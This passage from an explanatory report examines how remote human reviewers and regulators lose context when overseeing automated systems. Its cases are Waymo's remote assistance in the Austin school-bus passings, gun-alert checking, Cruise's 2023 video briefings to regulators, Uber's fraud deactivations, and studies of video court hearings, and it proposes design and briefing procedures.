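| The other traffic misled her | Vehicles do not normally stream past a loading bus, and one passed just before she answered. | She may not have noticed them. |
| She did not know the rule | The senator's office asks whether she had a US driving licence. | She worked in Michigan, and the staff known to hold foreign licences work abroad. The prompt also asked about signals, not about the law. |
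| She hurried or pressed the wrong button | Assistants usually answer within seconds. | Nothing published supports or excludes this. |

Several of these could be true together. For example, someone who sees an unclear picture may rely more on what other drivers do. The most useful evidence would be a precisely timestamped recording of the assistant's screen, showing which pictures she had and when she looked at them. Waymo told the senator that it logs every interaction, and it is a party to the investigation.

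The reason for the prompt's timing is also uncertain. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports for Reuters that the passing vehicles led the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB describes the two events together but does not say that one caused the other.

### Why the car's veto did not help

Every company told the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case casts doubt on this, as the senator's office argues, though vehicles can probably reject some kinds of bad advice more reliably than others. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because the car itself could detect a cyclist about to enter it. In Austin, the software had requested a fact that it could not determine confidently, so it had less information to check the answer against.

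Being unsure is different from knowing nothing, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software thinks there is an 80% chance that a bus's signals are on. Suppose also that assistants wrongly answer "No" in 2% of cases when the signals are on and rightly answer "No" in 98% when they are off. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are on after a "No" is

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 7.5%

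That risk is far too high for driving past a stop where children may be crossing. Software would wait or ask again if it treated the answer as evidence, but would go if it treated the answer as the truth. The NTSB has not said how Waymo's software weighed the answer or how confident it was before receiving it.

There is a dispute over who was driving in the Austin incident. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* says the industry holds the computer responsible for safety if the remote person has no steering wheel. His later slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), nevertheless say the remote assistant triggered the incident. Both can be right, because a remote assistant can start an error that the computer, as the driver, should have stopped.

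### What investigators have found since

Waymo cars had passed school buses before the January case. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that in December 2025 Waymo recalled software that could let a car drive on after slowing or stopping for a school bus. Waymo had already finished updating its cars by 17 November. The January case looked much the same from the street, but this time a person gave an answer after the car stopped and before it moved again. Changing only the driving software might not prevent a wrong answer from that person.

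The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). In November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents happened after the update and that NHTSA will examine why.

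The query does not establish that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The news accounts do not separate incidents in which an assistant answered a prompt from those in which the software acted alone, so it would be wrong to treat the whole series as evidence about remote assistance.

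Austin's reports exist largely because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. Koopman points out that Atlanta's reports depend on someone happening to see the car. Without a report, an assistant who wrongly answers "No" may never learn of the mistake, because the car drives away and the next request arrives. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025, with a visit of several days, and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry guide, but Waymo's summary doesn't include a rate of wrong answers.

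Remote staff can also be useful when the task is clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a Waymo striking a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January. The girl reported minor injuries. An assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Neither action required the assistant to spot a small detail in an image within seconds.

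### Checking gun alerts from schools

Some American schools run software that searches their camera feeds for guns. When the software flags an image, people elsewhere check it before or while the alert goes out. These reviewers have the same difficulty as a remote assistant, and the added difficulty that the people who receive their decision may be armed.

In October 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged a crisp packet held by a student at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, as a possible weapon. According to the principal's statement to families, the school district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police handcuffed and searched the student.

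In a Florida case that December, the error came earlier. Software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a middle-school student carrying a clarinet. The company's reviewers passed the image on as a possible gun, and the school went into lockdown. The student was wearing a military-style costume for a dress-up day. Someone at the school could have known about the dress-up day, but a remote reviewer probably could not. ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying it was better to send police than not to.

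That argument has some merit, because missing a real gun could cost many lives. But real guns are rare among flagged images, so most of the images that even careful reviewers confirm will be false alarms. Suppose one flagged image in 1,000 shows a gun, and reviewers correctly confirm 99% of guns but mistake 5% of harmless objects for guns. They will confirm about 50 harmless objects for every gun. Police who believe that a reviewer has verified a weapon may then confront a child holding a musical instrument. The message to police should therefore include how sure the reviewer was and what she could not see.

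### Designs that keep more of the situation

No published trial compares the designs below in remote assistance or gun-alert checking. The support for them comes from the incidents, calculation and related research, and the times are estimates.

The car could send the ten seconds of video from before its request, which the remote assistant could watch in five seconds at double speed. In Austin, a clip might have shown the stop arms before other vehicles crossed the view. For a gun alert, a clip could show a student taking crisps out of the packet. Five seconds is a short delay for a stopped car but may be too long for a moving one, so the assistant should be able to skip the clip.

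An "I cannot tell" button lets a remote assistant report doubt that a yes-or-no prompt would hide. Suppose she is asked whether a bus is loading, and wrongly passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. She should then answer "No" only when she is more than 99.9% sure, but if she is 95% sure and has only two buttons, she will probably press "No" anyway. A third button takes no longer to press, but the car needs a safe default for when she uses it. Companies already have defaults for when nobody answers. For example, Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

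For a school bus, the default is to stay put until the bus leaves, which might take half a minute. In other situations, stopping can also be dangerous. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo cars froze and blocked other cars during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. After a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance until a police officer got into the car and moved it, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

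Help also takes longer when a fault affects many cars. If 300 cars request help at the same time and each of 70 assistants needs ten seconds per answer, the last car waits about 50 seconds.

Gun alerts have no safe default, since doing nothing and sending armed police can both lead to deaths. If the reviewer answers "I cannot tell", the system could send the clip to someone at the school who may recognise the student or the object, and alert police that there may be a weapon but nobody has confirmed it. Checking with the school could take a minute or more, which is a serious delay if the gun is real.

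Prompts should ask neutral questions about one thing at a time. A "No" to the Austin prompt could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the software could not tell which. The prompt could be split into two questions: "What are the red lights on the bus doing?" and "What position is the stop arm in?" Each would offer the possible states and "I cannot see it". Asking two questions might add three or four seconds, but it would also let the software detect a contradiction, such as lights off but stop arm out. The screen should also show what the car will do with the answer, so that the assistant knows how sure she needs to be.

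Suppose a second assistant reviews the same image as the first, and each wrongly answers "No" in 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04% of cases. But if half of each assistant's errors come from a poor picture that misleads everyone, both will be wrong in about 1% of cases, so adding the second assistant only halves the risk. Giving her a different camera view or an earlier clip should help more than showing her the same image.

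Two reviewers working at the same time take as long as the slower one, while working one after the other takes about twice as long as a single review. To save staff time, the company could require a second opinion only when the first answer would let the car move past a possible hazard. The car would wait if the two reviewers disagreed.

Clark and Brennan's account of grounding implies that the sender of a correction should confirm that it arrived, and the Baltimore County case shows why. When a checker cancels an alert, the cancellation should go to everyone who received the original, and the checker should telephone anyone who does not acknowledge it within a few seconds. The checker should also tell the police directly, in case someone has already called them. This takes perhaps a minute of the checker's time, but it need not delay the first alert.

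The remote assistant could stay connected until the car has cleared the hazard, instead of returning to the pool as soon as the car proceeds. If she sees the stop arm only as it sets off, she could still withdraw her answer, because a car accelerating gently at 1.5 metres per second squared covers about three metres in its first two seconds. Staying ten extra seconds on every request would require many more staff, so it makes sense to do this only for school buses, crossings and similar hazards.

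Operators can also avoid some situations that would need remote judgment. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they obeyed the law. Waymo refused. If it had agreed, it would have lost some trips, but a remote assistant in Michigan would have had fewer school buses to judge.

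## Showing evidence to regulators over a video call

A regulator who watches a company's video of an accident may not know what to look for, unlike the remote assistant in Austin, who had a specific question to answer about the picture on her screen. The company may already know what the video shows. Cruise's briefings on 3 October 2023 are an unusually well-documented example of this.

### What was on the video

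The evening before, a human driver in a Nissan had hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) puts the pause before the car moved again at about a twentieth of a second.

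Most of what is known about the briefings comes from a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote and Cruise filed with one of its state regulators (Cruise, 2024). The firm interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents.

Cruise's fullest video lasted 45 seconds, had no sound and showed nine camera views at once. According to Quinn Emanuel, the dragging was visible in one of the nine. The car's second movement, when it dragged the woman, lasted about seven seconds on Koopman's timeline. A viewer had to be looking at the right part of the screen during those seconds to see it, and could miss it completely if the video call froze for that long.

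More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the first briefing. An engineer had posted about it at 3:45 a.m., and managers discussed it at 6:00 and 6:45. They were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan. For the briefings, staff planned to describe the accident in general terms, play the video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

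### Three briefings with a poor connection

Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, presented the video at all four meetings that day. The first was with the Mayor's transport adviser. Quinn Emanuel puts that meeting at 9:05 a.m. in one place and 10:05 in another. The later time seems more likely, because Wood was apparently in a planning meeting at 9:05.

Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president who also took part, recalled that the video played twice, with connection problems. The adviser reacted visibly when the Nissan hit the woman. According to Raman, the adviser also noticed that the Cruise car moved again but did not ask about dragging. Neither Cruise employee brought it up. Raman said she did not yet know about the dragging and did not notice it in the video.

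At 10:30, six Cruise employees met six NHTSA officials online. NHTSA had asked by e-mail how the car moved after the impact, and whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise's team expected to discuss this. In the planning meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had agreed what to say if officials asked why the car stopped and then moved forward.

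The officials did not ask. Wood played the video two or three times, but it kept stopping or turning black or white. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. An official asked whether the remote assistant could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. Wood answered yes to both. The U.S. Attorney's Office's later *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* attributes the dragging to the car's failure to detect the woman underneath it, which is hard to reconcile with his second answer.

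Someone also remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether Wood or an official said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, when firefighters wanted the car to stay put, but Cruise employees later worried that it could have left NHTSA thinking the car had never moved. As the meeting ended, officials thanked Cruise and said the video was worth a thousand words. A Cruise lawyer at the meeting wrote to a colleague that the picture had cut out before the car started moving again.

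Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video at 1:40 p.m., less than three hours after the meeting. NHTSA later said it discovered the omission by watching the video, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

The third meeting, at 11:30, was with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Its director sat with two Cruise executives in Cruise's offices. Six more Cruise employees and eight officials from the DMV and the highway patrol joined remotely.

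Most of the Cruise participants told Quinn Emanuel that Wood played the 45-second video, again with connection problems. These problems are not in the meeting notes, but Wood apologised for them in a message straight afterwards. One official asked to see the video again to understand what the pedestrian had done. Some Cruise participants recalled officials looking away in shock. Cruise's chief legal officer, who was in the room, said he had mostly watched the DMV officials' reactions.

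Wood and Raman recalled that Wood mentioned a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop made to reduce the risk of a crash. An official who knew the term might have realised that the car had tried to pull over, but not that a woman was underneath it. Nobody mentioned or asked about the dragging. The director's presence at Cruise's offices made no apparent difference, presumably because he was watching the same shared video as everyone else.

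### What the DMV says it saw

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives as grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It states that the video shown on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another agency, which a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

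Cruise had at least five versions of the video, lasting 4, 12, 14, 21 and 45 seconds, and the evidence conflicts on which one the DMV saw. The meeting's agenda linked to the 12-second version, and one Cruise participant, like the DMV, recalled that Wood had not shown the full video. But Wood said that his media player's history listed only the 45-second version. When he showed the DMV a new six-view compilation on 13 October, an official reportedly objected that it was not the video they had seen and asked where the nine-camera view was. This suggests that officials had seen nine views ten days earlier, but it doesn't establish how much of the video had played.

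Cruise's security analysts examined Wood's computer and found that he had the 45-second file at the time and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not determine which version he played or whether it reached the end. Quinn Emanuel concludes that the version he played was probably the full video, and that connection problems may well have kept officials from seeing the dragging.

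On that reading, both sides may be describing what they saw. If a video freezes when a car stops and the presenter then moves on, it looks to the viewer as if the video ended there.

### A meeting where the video worked

At 3:30 p.m., Wood showed the 45-second video to four officials from the city's transport agency, police and fire department, and this time the connection held. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked Wood to replay the video. Wood played it as many as six times. One official said, "this car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" Cruise's staff confirmed this and answered questions about why the car had moved.

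Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video before. One described the car setting off again as a "jolt of lightning". The other found the movement very obvious but did not recall seeing the dragging. So the connection probably mattered a great deal, though even people with a clear picture could miss something.

This comparison is suggestive, but it is not an experiment. With four meetings, one good connection and one discussion of the dragging, the two would coincide by chance one time in four. The groups also differed in ways that could have affected what they noticed:

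- Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, and the police were investigating the accident.
- Cruise's staff regarded the transport agency as a frequent opponent, so its official may have watched more critically.
- City officials had no regulatory power over robotaxis, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out. They may have come with different questions from those of NHTSA or the DMV.
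- They saw the video more often, but partly because one of them had noticed the movement and asked for a replay.

If Raman is right, the Mayor's adviser noticed the second movement despite the poor connection and still did not ask about the dragging, so a better connection might not have been enough in that meeting.

### How far to trust the report

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The firm did not interview any of the regulators, so its account of what officials saw depends mostly on Cruise's employees and their messages. Several contractors who had been at the scene or in the remote assistance centre declined to speak or did not reply.

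The report nevertheless harshly criticizes Cruise for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and Cruise accepted its conclusions. It also found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. That finding helped Cruise the most, but it deserves more caution because two employees had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel argues that relief afterwards does not prove a plan to deceive, and that Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA a video it was trying to hide from the DMV.

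Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are harder to defend. The form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the first report, filed on the afternoon of 3 October, and an update about a week later both left out the second movement. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and company lawyers reviewed it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* confirms that the agency already had the video by then, but Cruise still had to pay $1.5 million for the omissions.

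In November 2024 Cruise also accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That charge concerned the written report, not the video calls. The U.S. Attorney's Office and Quinn Emanuel agree that Cruise tried to show the dragging on the NHTSA call and that this part of the video did not play. The evidence that the video failed is therefore much stronger for NHTSA than for the DMV.

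### How video changes a conversation

Experiments on video calls help explain why officials might not ask about something that puzzled them. *Conversations Over Video Conferences* (O'Conaill, Whittaker and Wilbur, 1993) compared work meetings held in person with meetings over two video systems. One system delayed the sound and carried only one speaker at a time, while the other had good pictures and almost no delay. On the poorer system, people talked for longer at a stretch, interrupted less and gave fewer signals that they were listening, such as "mm-hm", than they did in person. Meetings on the better system were more like those in person, but people still handed over to the next speaker more formally.

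Modern video software still slows turn-taking. In *Zoom Disrupts the Rhythm of Conversation* (2022), Boland, Fonseca and colleagues found that the average gap between speakers was 135 milliseconds in person and 487 milliseconds over Zoom. Transmission delay would not explain the whole increase. In person, an official might say "wait, did it just move?" while the car is still moving, but on a call the presenter may have gone on to something else before the official finds a chance to speak.

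Neither study tested whether presenters mistake silence for understanding. Clark and Brennan's account of common ground suggests that they might, since a speaker who gets no positive sign of understanding has to guess what the silence means. Cruise seems to have misread the silence of officials at its first briefing with NHTSA. In its notes for a call with the agency on 13 October, Cruise complained that the officials had not expressed any remaining concerns at that briefing, but they had not seen the part of the video that would have concerned them.

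Sharing a screen can add to the confusion. The pairs that Gergle and colleagues studied benefited from seeing the same workspace, but people on a video call can wrongly believe they are seeing the same thing. A video may play smoothly for the presenter while it freezes for a viewer, and even if the viewer reports the freeze, the presenter may not know which seconds the viewer missed.

Video can still work well for some conversations. O'Reilly and colleagues (2007), in *Is Telepsychiatry Equivalent to Face-to-Face Psychiatry?*, randomly assigned 495 patients in Ontario to see a psychiatrist in person or by video, and found equivalent clinical results. A psychiatrist leads the conversation with questions and can return to a point that was unclear, whereas the regulators at Cruise's briefings depended on a short recording to know what to ask. That difference may matter more than the medium,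 though a psychiatric consultation is only distantly comparable to a regulatory briefing.

### A briefing procedure

The procedure below is for a company that has to show a regulator what its AI system did. It would work equally well for a screen recording of a software agent. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the experiments support only two of its steps, both indirectly.

| Step | What it rests on |
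|---|---|
| 1. Send the original file before the call. | This case: NHTSA discovered the dragging from the file. |
| 2. State the worst facts aloud and in writing. | This case |
| 3. Show the important camera view by itself and say where to look. | Experiments on shared views, indirectly, and this case |
| 4. Stop after the important moment and ask each viewer for questions. | Experiments on turn-taking, indirectly |
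| 5. Ask a viewer to say back what she saw. | The theory of common ground, and this case |
| 6. Log what each side's screen displayed. | This case |
| 7. After any fault, go back and play the affected part again. | This case |

Cruise could have sent NHTSA the video before they met. Its staff had a link to the 45-second video by 6:28 a.m., four hours before the meeting. But the notes from their planning meeting suggest waiting, and NHTSA didn't send an upload link until 10:59, as its meeting with Cruise was ending. A regulator should therefore send the upload link with the meeting invitation. A company may reasonably worry about leaks when a video shows someone's injuries, and a secure upload with a named list of viewers would reduce that risk.

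The regulator should ask for the original recording as well as any new compilation. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the collision until the police told the remote assistant to disable the car. Three days later, Cruise showed it a nine-minute video with six views, leaving out the low front cameras, which had shown the impact and the second movement most clearly. The DMV insisted on the 45-second version and received it that day, ten days after the first briefing.

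The second step matters most because it does not depend on the video. Cruise could have done it in one sentence: "After stopping, the car moved about 20 feet with the woman underneath it." The company can add that its analysis is preliminary, as Cruise had planned to say if officials asked.

With invented figures, suppose that a bad connection hides the important seconds in 30% of briefings, and that viewers with a clear picture overlook them in 20%. The video then conveys the fact in 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of briefings. If the presenter also states it, and viewers take in the statement 95% of the time regardless of what they saw, the share rises to

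1 − (0.44 × 0.05) = 97.8%

A connection that freezes the picture may also break up the sound, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The company should therefore also e-mail the sentence before the call. It should include the same facts in any formal report, and whoever writes that report should have seen the video.

To check what a viewer saw, the presenter should ask a specific question, such as "What did the car do after it first stopped?" She could answer yes to "Is that clear?" without having seen the important part. If the video shows the car moving again but she says that it stayed where it was, the presenter knows at once that she missed the movement. Some officials may feel tested, so the presenter can explain that he is checking the connection.

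The log should record the file's name, the parts played and the times. A recording made on the presenter's computer shows only what he sent, so the regulator should also record the call at its own end. If the video shows injuries, both sides need to agree beforehand who can keep the recordings and for how long. After a fault, the presenter should ask each viewer what they last saw and restart about ten seconds before that point. If the picture freezes again, he should stop the briefing until the viewers can play the file themselves.

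Regulators can't rely on the company to do all this. Before the call ends, they can ask what happened after the last frame of the video, whether a longer version exists, and what the company considers the most serious fact about the incident. On 3 October, Cruise's team had prepared an answer to the first question and had already discussed the third.

Offers of evidence should be in writing too. Cruise also phoned the California Public Utilities Commission that day. The Cruise employee recalled offering to show the video, and some internal messages support his account, but the commission's analyst said in a sworn declaration that the employee had made no such offer. An e-mail with the video attached would have settled whether he offered it.

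## Contesting a decision or a finding from a distance

People may want to dispute a conclusion reached by an AI system or a remote reviewer. A driver who loses access to a taxi app may say that the company's software mistook him for a fraudster, and a hospital may say that an auditor misread its logs. Both are using the channel back, which can recover information that earlier stages of a review lost. The driver has few of the records and may not know exactly what the company thinks he did, whereas the hospital has more records than the auditor and may also be paying her.

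| | A person disputing a decision about him | An organisation disputing a reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to know | What the company decided, which facts it relied on, what part the software played, and how long he has to object | Which requirement the reviewer applied, which records she used, and how she got from them to the finding |
| Needs to show | That a recorded fact is wrong, or that something outside the records explains it | That the evidence is wrong or incomplete, or that the requirement does not apply |
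| Needs to be able to ask for | The data, a conversation with someone who can reverse the decision, and reasons | The exact passages she relied on, a fresh check, and a decision by someone other than her |
| Main danger | He never objects, or nobody considers what he says | The objection delays or weakens a correct finding |

### Uber's distant fraud reviewers

Litigation over Uber drivers' accounts shows that human review may add little when the reviewers never hear from the person concerned. Uber's risk team used software to detect possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of an early judgment, the company deactivated a driver's account only if two members of the team agreed. The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020) reports that when four drivers sued that year, Uber said its specialists had reviewed each case manually.

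The first court accepted that people had been sufficiently involved, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, in one of three linked judgments about Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the reviewers worked in Kraków and that Uber said they had investigated every case after receiving a fraud signal. But nobody from Uber had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. Uber also gave the court no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. A press release from the drivers' side, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

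The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. The court therefore treated the decisions as fully automated. WageIndicator ends its summary by saying that people had intervened meaningfully in every case, but this conflicts with its own account of the court's reasoning and with Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for working conditions.

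Distance alone did not cause the problem, since a team in Amsterdam that read the same signals and spoke to nobody would have been just as poorly informed. Requiring two employees to agree adds little if both see only what the software flagged, just as a second remote assistant adds little if both assistants are looking at the same poor picture.

The judgment also suggests that a company that wants to rely on human review should record which files the reviewers opened, how often they contacted the person, and how often they rejected the software's signal. Suppose reviewers reject none of 500 randomly chosen fraud signals. If they recognise every false alarm, false alarms probably make up less than about 0.6% of signals (3 divided by 500). Fraud software is rarely that accurate, so the reviewers are more likely approving whatever they receive.

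The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and whether Uber had used them lawfully. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that Uber had not justified refusing their request entirely.

The drivers were still waiting for an explanation after they won. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber replied that it was protecting trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

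OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, says the Dutch regulator has since fined Uber for suspending accounts without enough human oversight. The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated, so anyone relying on the amount should check it against the regulator's decision. A collective claim published by de Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

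### Rights to human review and an explanation

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or other legislation authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

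The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because a company can argue that the article no longer applies if an employee reviews the software's output before the decision. The Amsterdam ruling makes this argument harder, because it requires the review to be more than a formality.

Article 15 also entitles people to useful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) notes a disagreement over whether this right covers all automated decision-making or only the kind described in Article 22. On the narrower reading, a driver could lose the right because a human had properly reviewed his case, even if the software's signal had started the case.

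The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes software used in decisions about ending someone's work contract.

| Provision | What it requires | What it gives a challenger |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The company must provide human intervention and let the person state his view and contest the decision. | A way to object, if the decision was solely automated |
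| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. | Nothing directly, but a reviewer who is able to overrule the software |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses certain systems in decisions about them. | Notice, and a better chance that the evidence still exists |
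| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation must explain the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision. | An explanation, but no right to a different outcome |

Most of the AI Act provisions in this table do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It is less clear how the delay affects Article 86, because it is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification. For now, a driver in the same position would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

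### How video affects the person appearing

The right to express a point of view does not specify whether the person can do so in a room, on a video call or only in a web form. The best evidence on whether the format matters comes from courts. *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) compared US deportation cases heard by video with cases heard in person. Judges decided the cases in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and all the people concerned were adults detained throughout their cases. The study used a national sample of 153,835 cases and a sample of 59,525 from eight cities that often used both methods. In the table, "relief" means permission to stay in the country lawfully.

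| | National, in person | National, video | Eight cities, in person | Eight cities, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a lawyer | 18% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| Applied for relief | 10% | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Received relief, among those who applied | 40% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Judge ordered deportation | 80% | 83% | 83% | 88% |

People on video were more likely to end up with a deportation order, mainly because fewer of them applied for relief from deportation. In the national sample, 10% of people applied in person and 7% by video. In both groups 40% of applicants succeeded, so about 4 in every 100 people received relief in person and 2.8 by video.

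Eagly then adjusted the eight-city results for judge, nationality, type of charge, year and, where relevant, whether the person had a lawyer. The predicted share of people applying for relief was 8.6% in person and 4.5% by video. The difference in how often judges granted relief was no longer statistically significant.

People on video were also less persistent in other ways. Among those who received extra time to find a lawyer, 29% found one, compared with 36% of those who appeared in person. After a deportation order, 3.3% appealed, compared with 4.3% of those who appeared in person. Based on interviews and visits to courts, Eagly suggests that this was because people saw video as unfair, had technical difficulties, had poorer contact with lawyers and judges, and appeared without family or other members of the public present. A representative of the immigration judges' association told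 her that people on video see the judge as a "disembodied head on the television".

This was not an experiment, but officials were not sending weak cases to video. Whether a hearing was held by video mostly depended on where the government held the person and whether the judge's courtroom had the equipment, and courts assigned cases to judges in rotation. A more serious problem is that a detention centre far from the court may also be far from lawyers, so distance rather than video may explain some of the difference in representation. Distance from lawyers explains less of the difference in applications, which remained after adjusting for whether the person had a lawyer.

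Equal success rates also don't prove that judges treated both groups alike. Suppose the 3 in 100 people who did not apply because of video had weak cases, with a 10% chance of success in person. The other 7 in 100 would then have had about a 53% chance in person (3.7 out of 7), and their actual 40% would mean that judges were harsher on video. If the missing cases were as strong as the rest, judges were no harsher on video. Court records can't show which is true, because they contain no rulings on applications that people didn't make.

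### How video affects the judge

In Cook County, which includes Chicago, judges' bail decisions changed after hearings moved to video. Starting on 1 June 1999, most people arrested in the city for serious crimes attended their bail hearings by closed-circuit television, although they were only in the basement of the court building. In *Efficiency and Cost*, Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010) analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007 and compared the trends before and after the change.

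After adjustment for inflation, the average bail amount rose by $20,958, or 51%. For six crimes examined separately, such as burglary and armed robbery, the increases ranged from 54% to 90%. Homicide and serious sexual assault cases, which were still heard in person, served as a comparison group. Bail in those cases rose by 13%, which could easily be due to chance. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 31%, so even the top of that range is well below 51%.

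The sudden jump is strong evidence that something about the new procedure raised bail, but Diamond and colleagues could not tell which part. The black-and-white picture flickered and showed dark-skinned defendants poorly. A defendant who looked at the judge on his monitor seemed to be avoiding eye contact, because the camera was elsewhere. His lawyer was upstairs and had never met him. The average hearing lasted about 30 seconds. The county had also moved hearings from neighbourhood courts to one central court only months earlier, which gave each public defender many more cases a day.

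Judges may therefore have been reacting as much to worse information from the lawyers as to the video image. Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers randomly provided lawyers to some defendants attending bail reviews by video. Those with lawyers were more likely to have their bail reduced or to go free without paying, so a prepared advocate can evidently help even when the defendant is on a screen.

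Cook County returned to in-person hearings in December 2008, after a lawsuit. The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab notes that the study covered only serious crimes and bail amounts, and says it found no research on remote hearings for minor offences.

Recent accounts are more favourable to video. GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, observed 22 immigration hearings from 11 courts. Officials, judges and lawyers told it that their experience of remote hearings was generally good. They said the hearings saved time and money and made it easier for people to get private lawyers, though some also had concerns. CAIR Coalition (2023), which represents detained immigrants, says lawyers can avoid drives of five hours or more and take on more clients.

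This seems to conflict with Eagly's finding that people on video were less likely to have a lawyer. Lawyers themselves can now join from their offices instead of travelling, which may explain the difference. But the favourable views in GAO's summary come from professionals, whereas more than four in five people in Eagly's national sample had no lawyer. Professionals are well placed to judge whether a hearing ran smoothly, but they are less likely to know about someone who gave up before asking for anything.

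### How far the court studies apply to AI decisions

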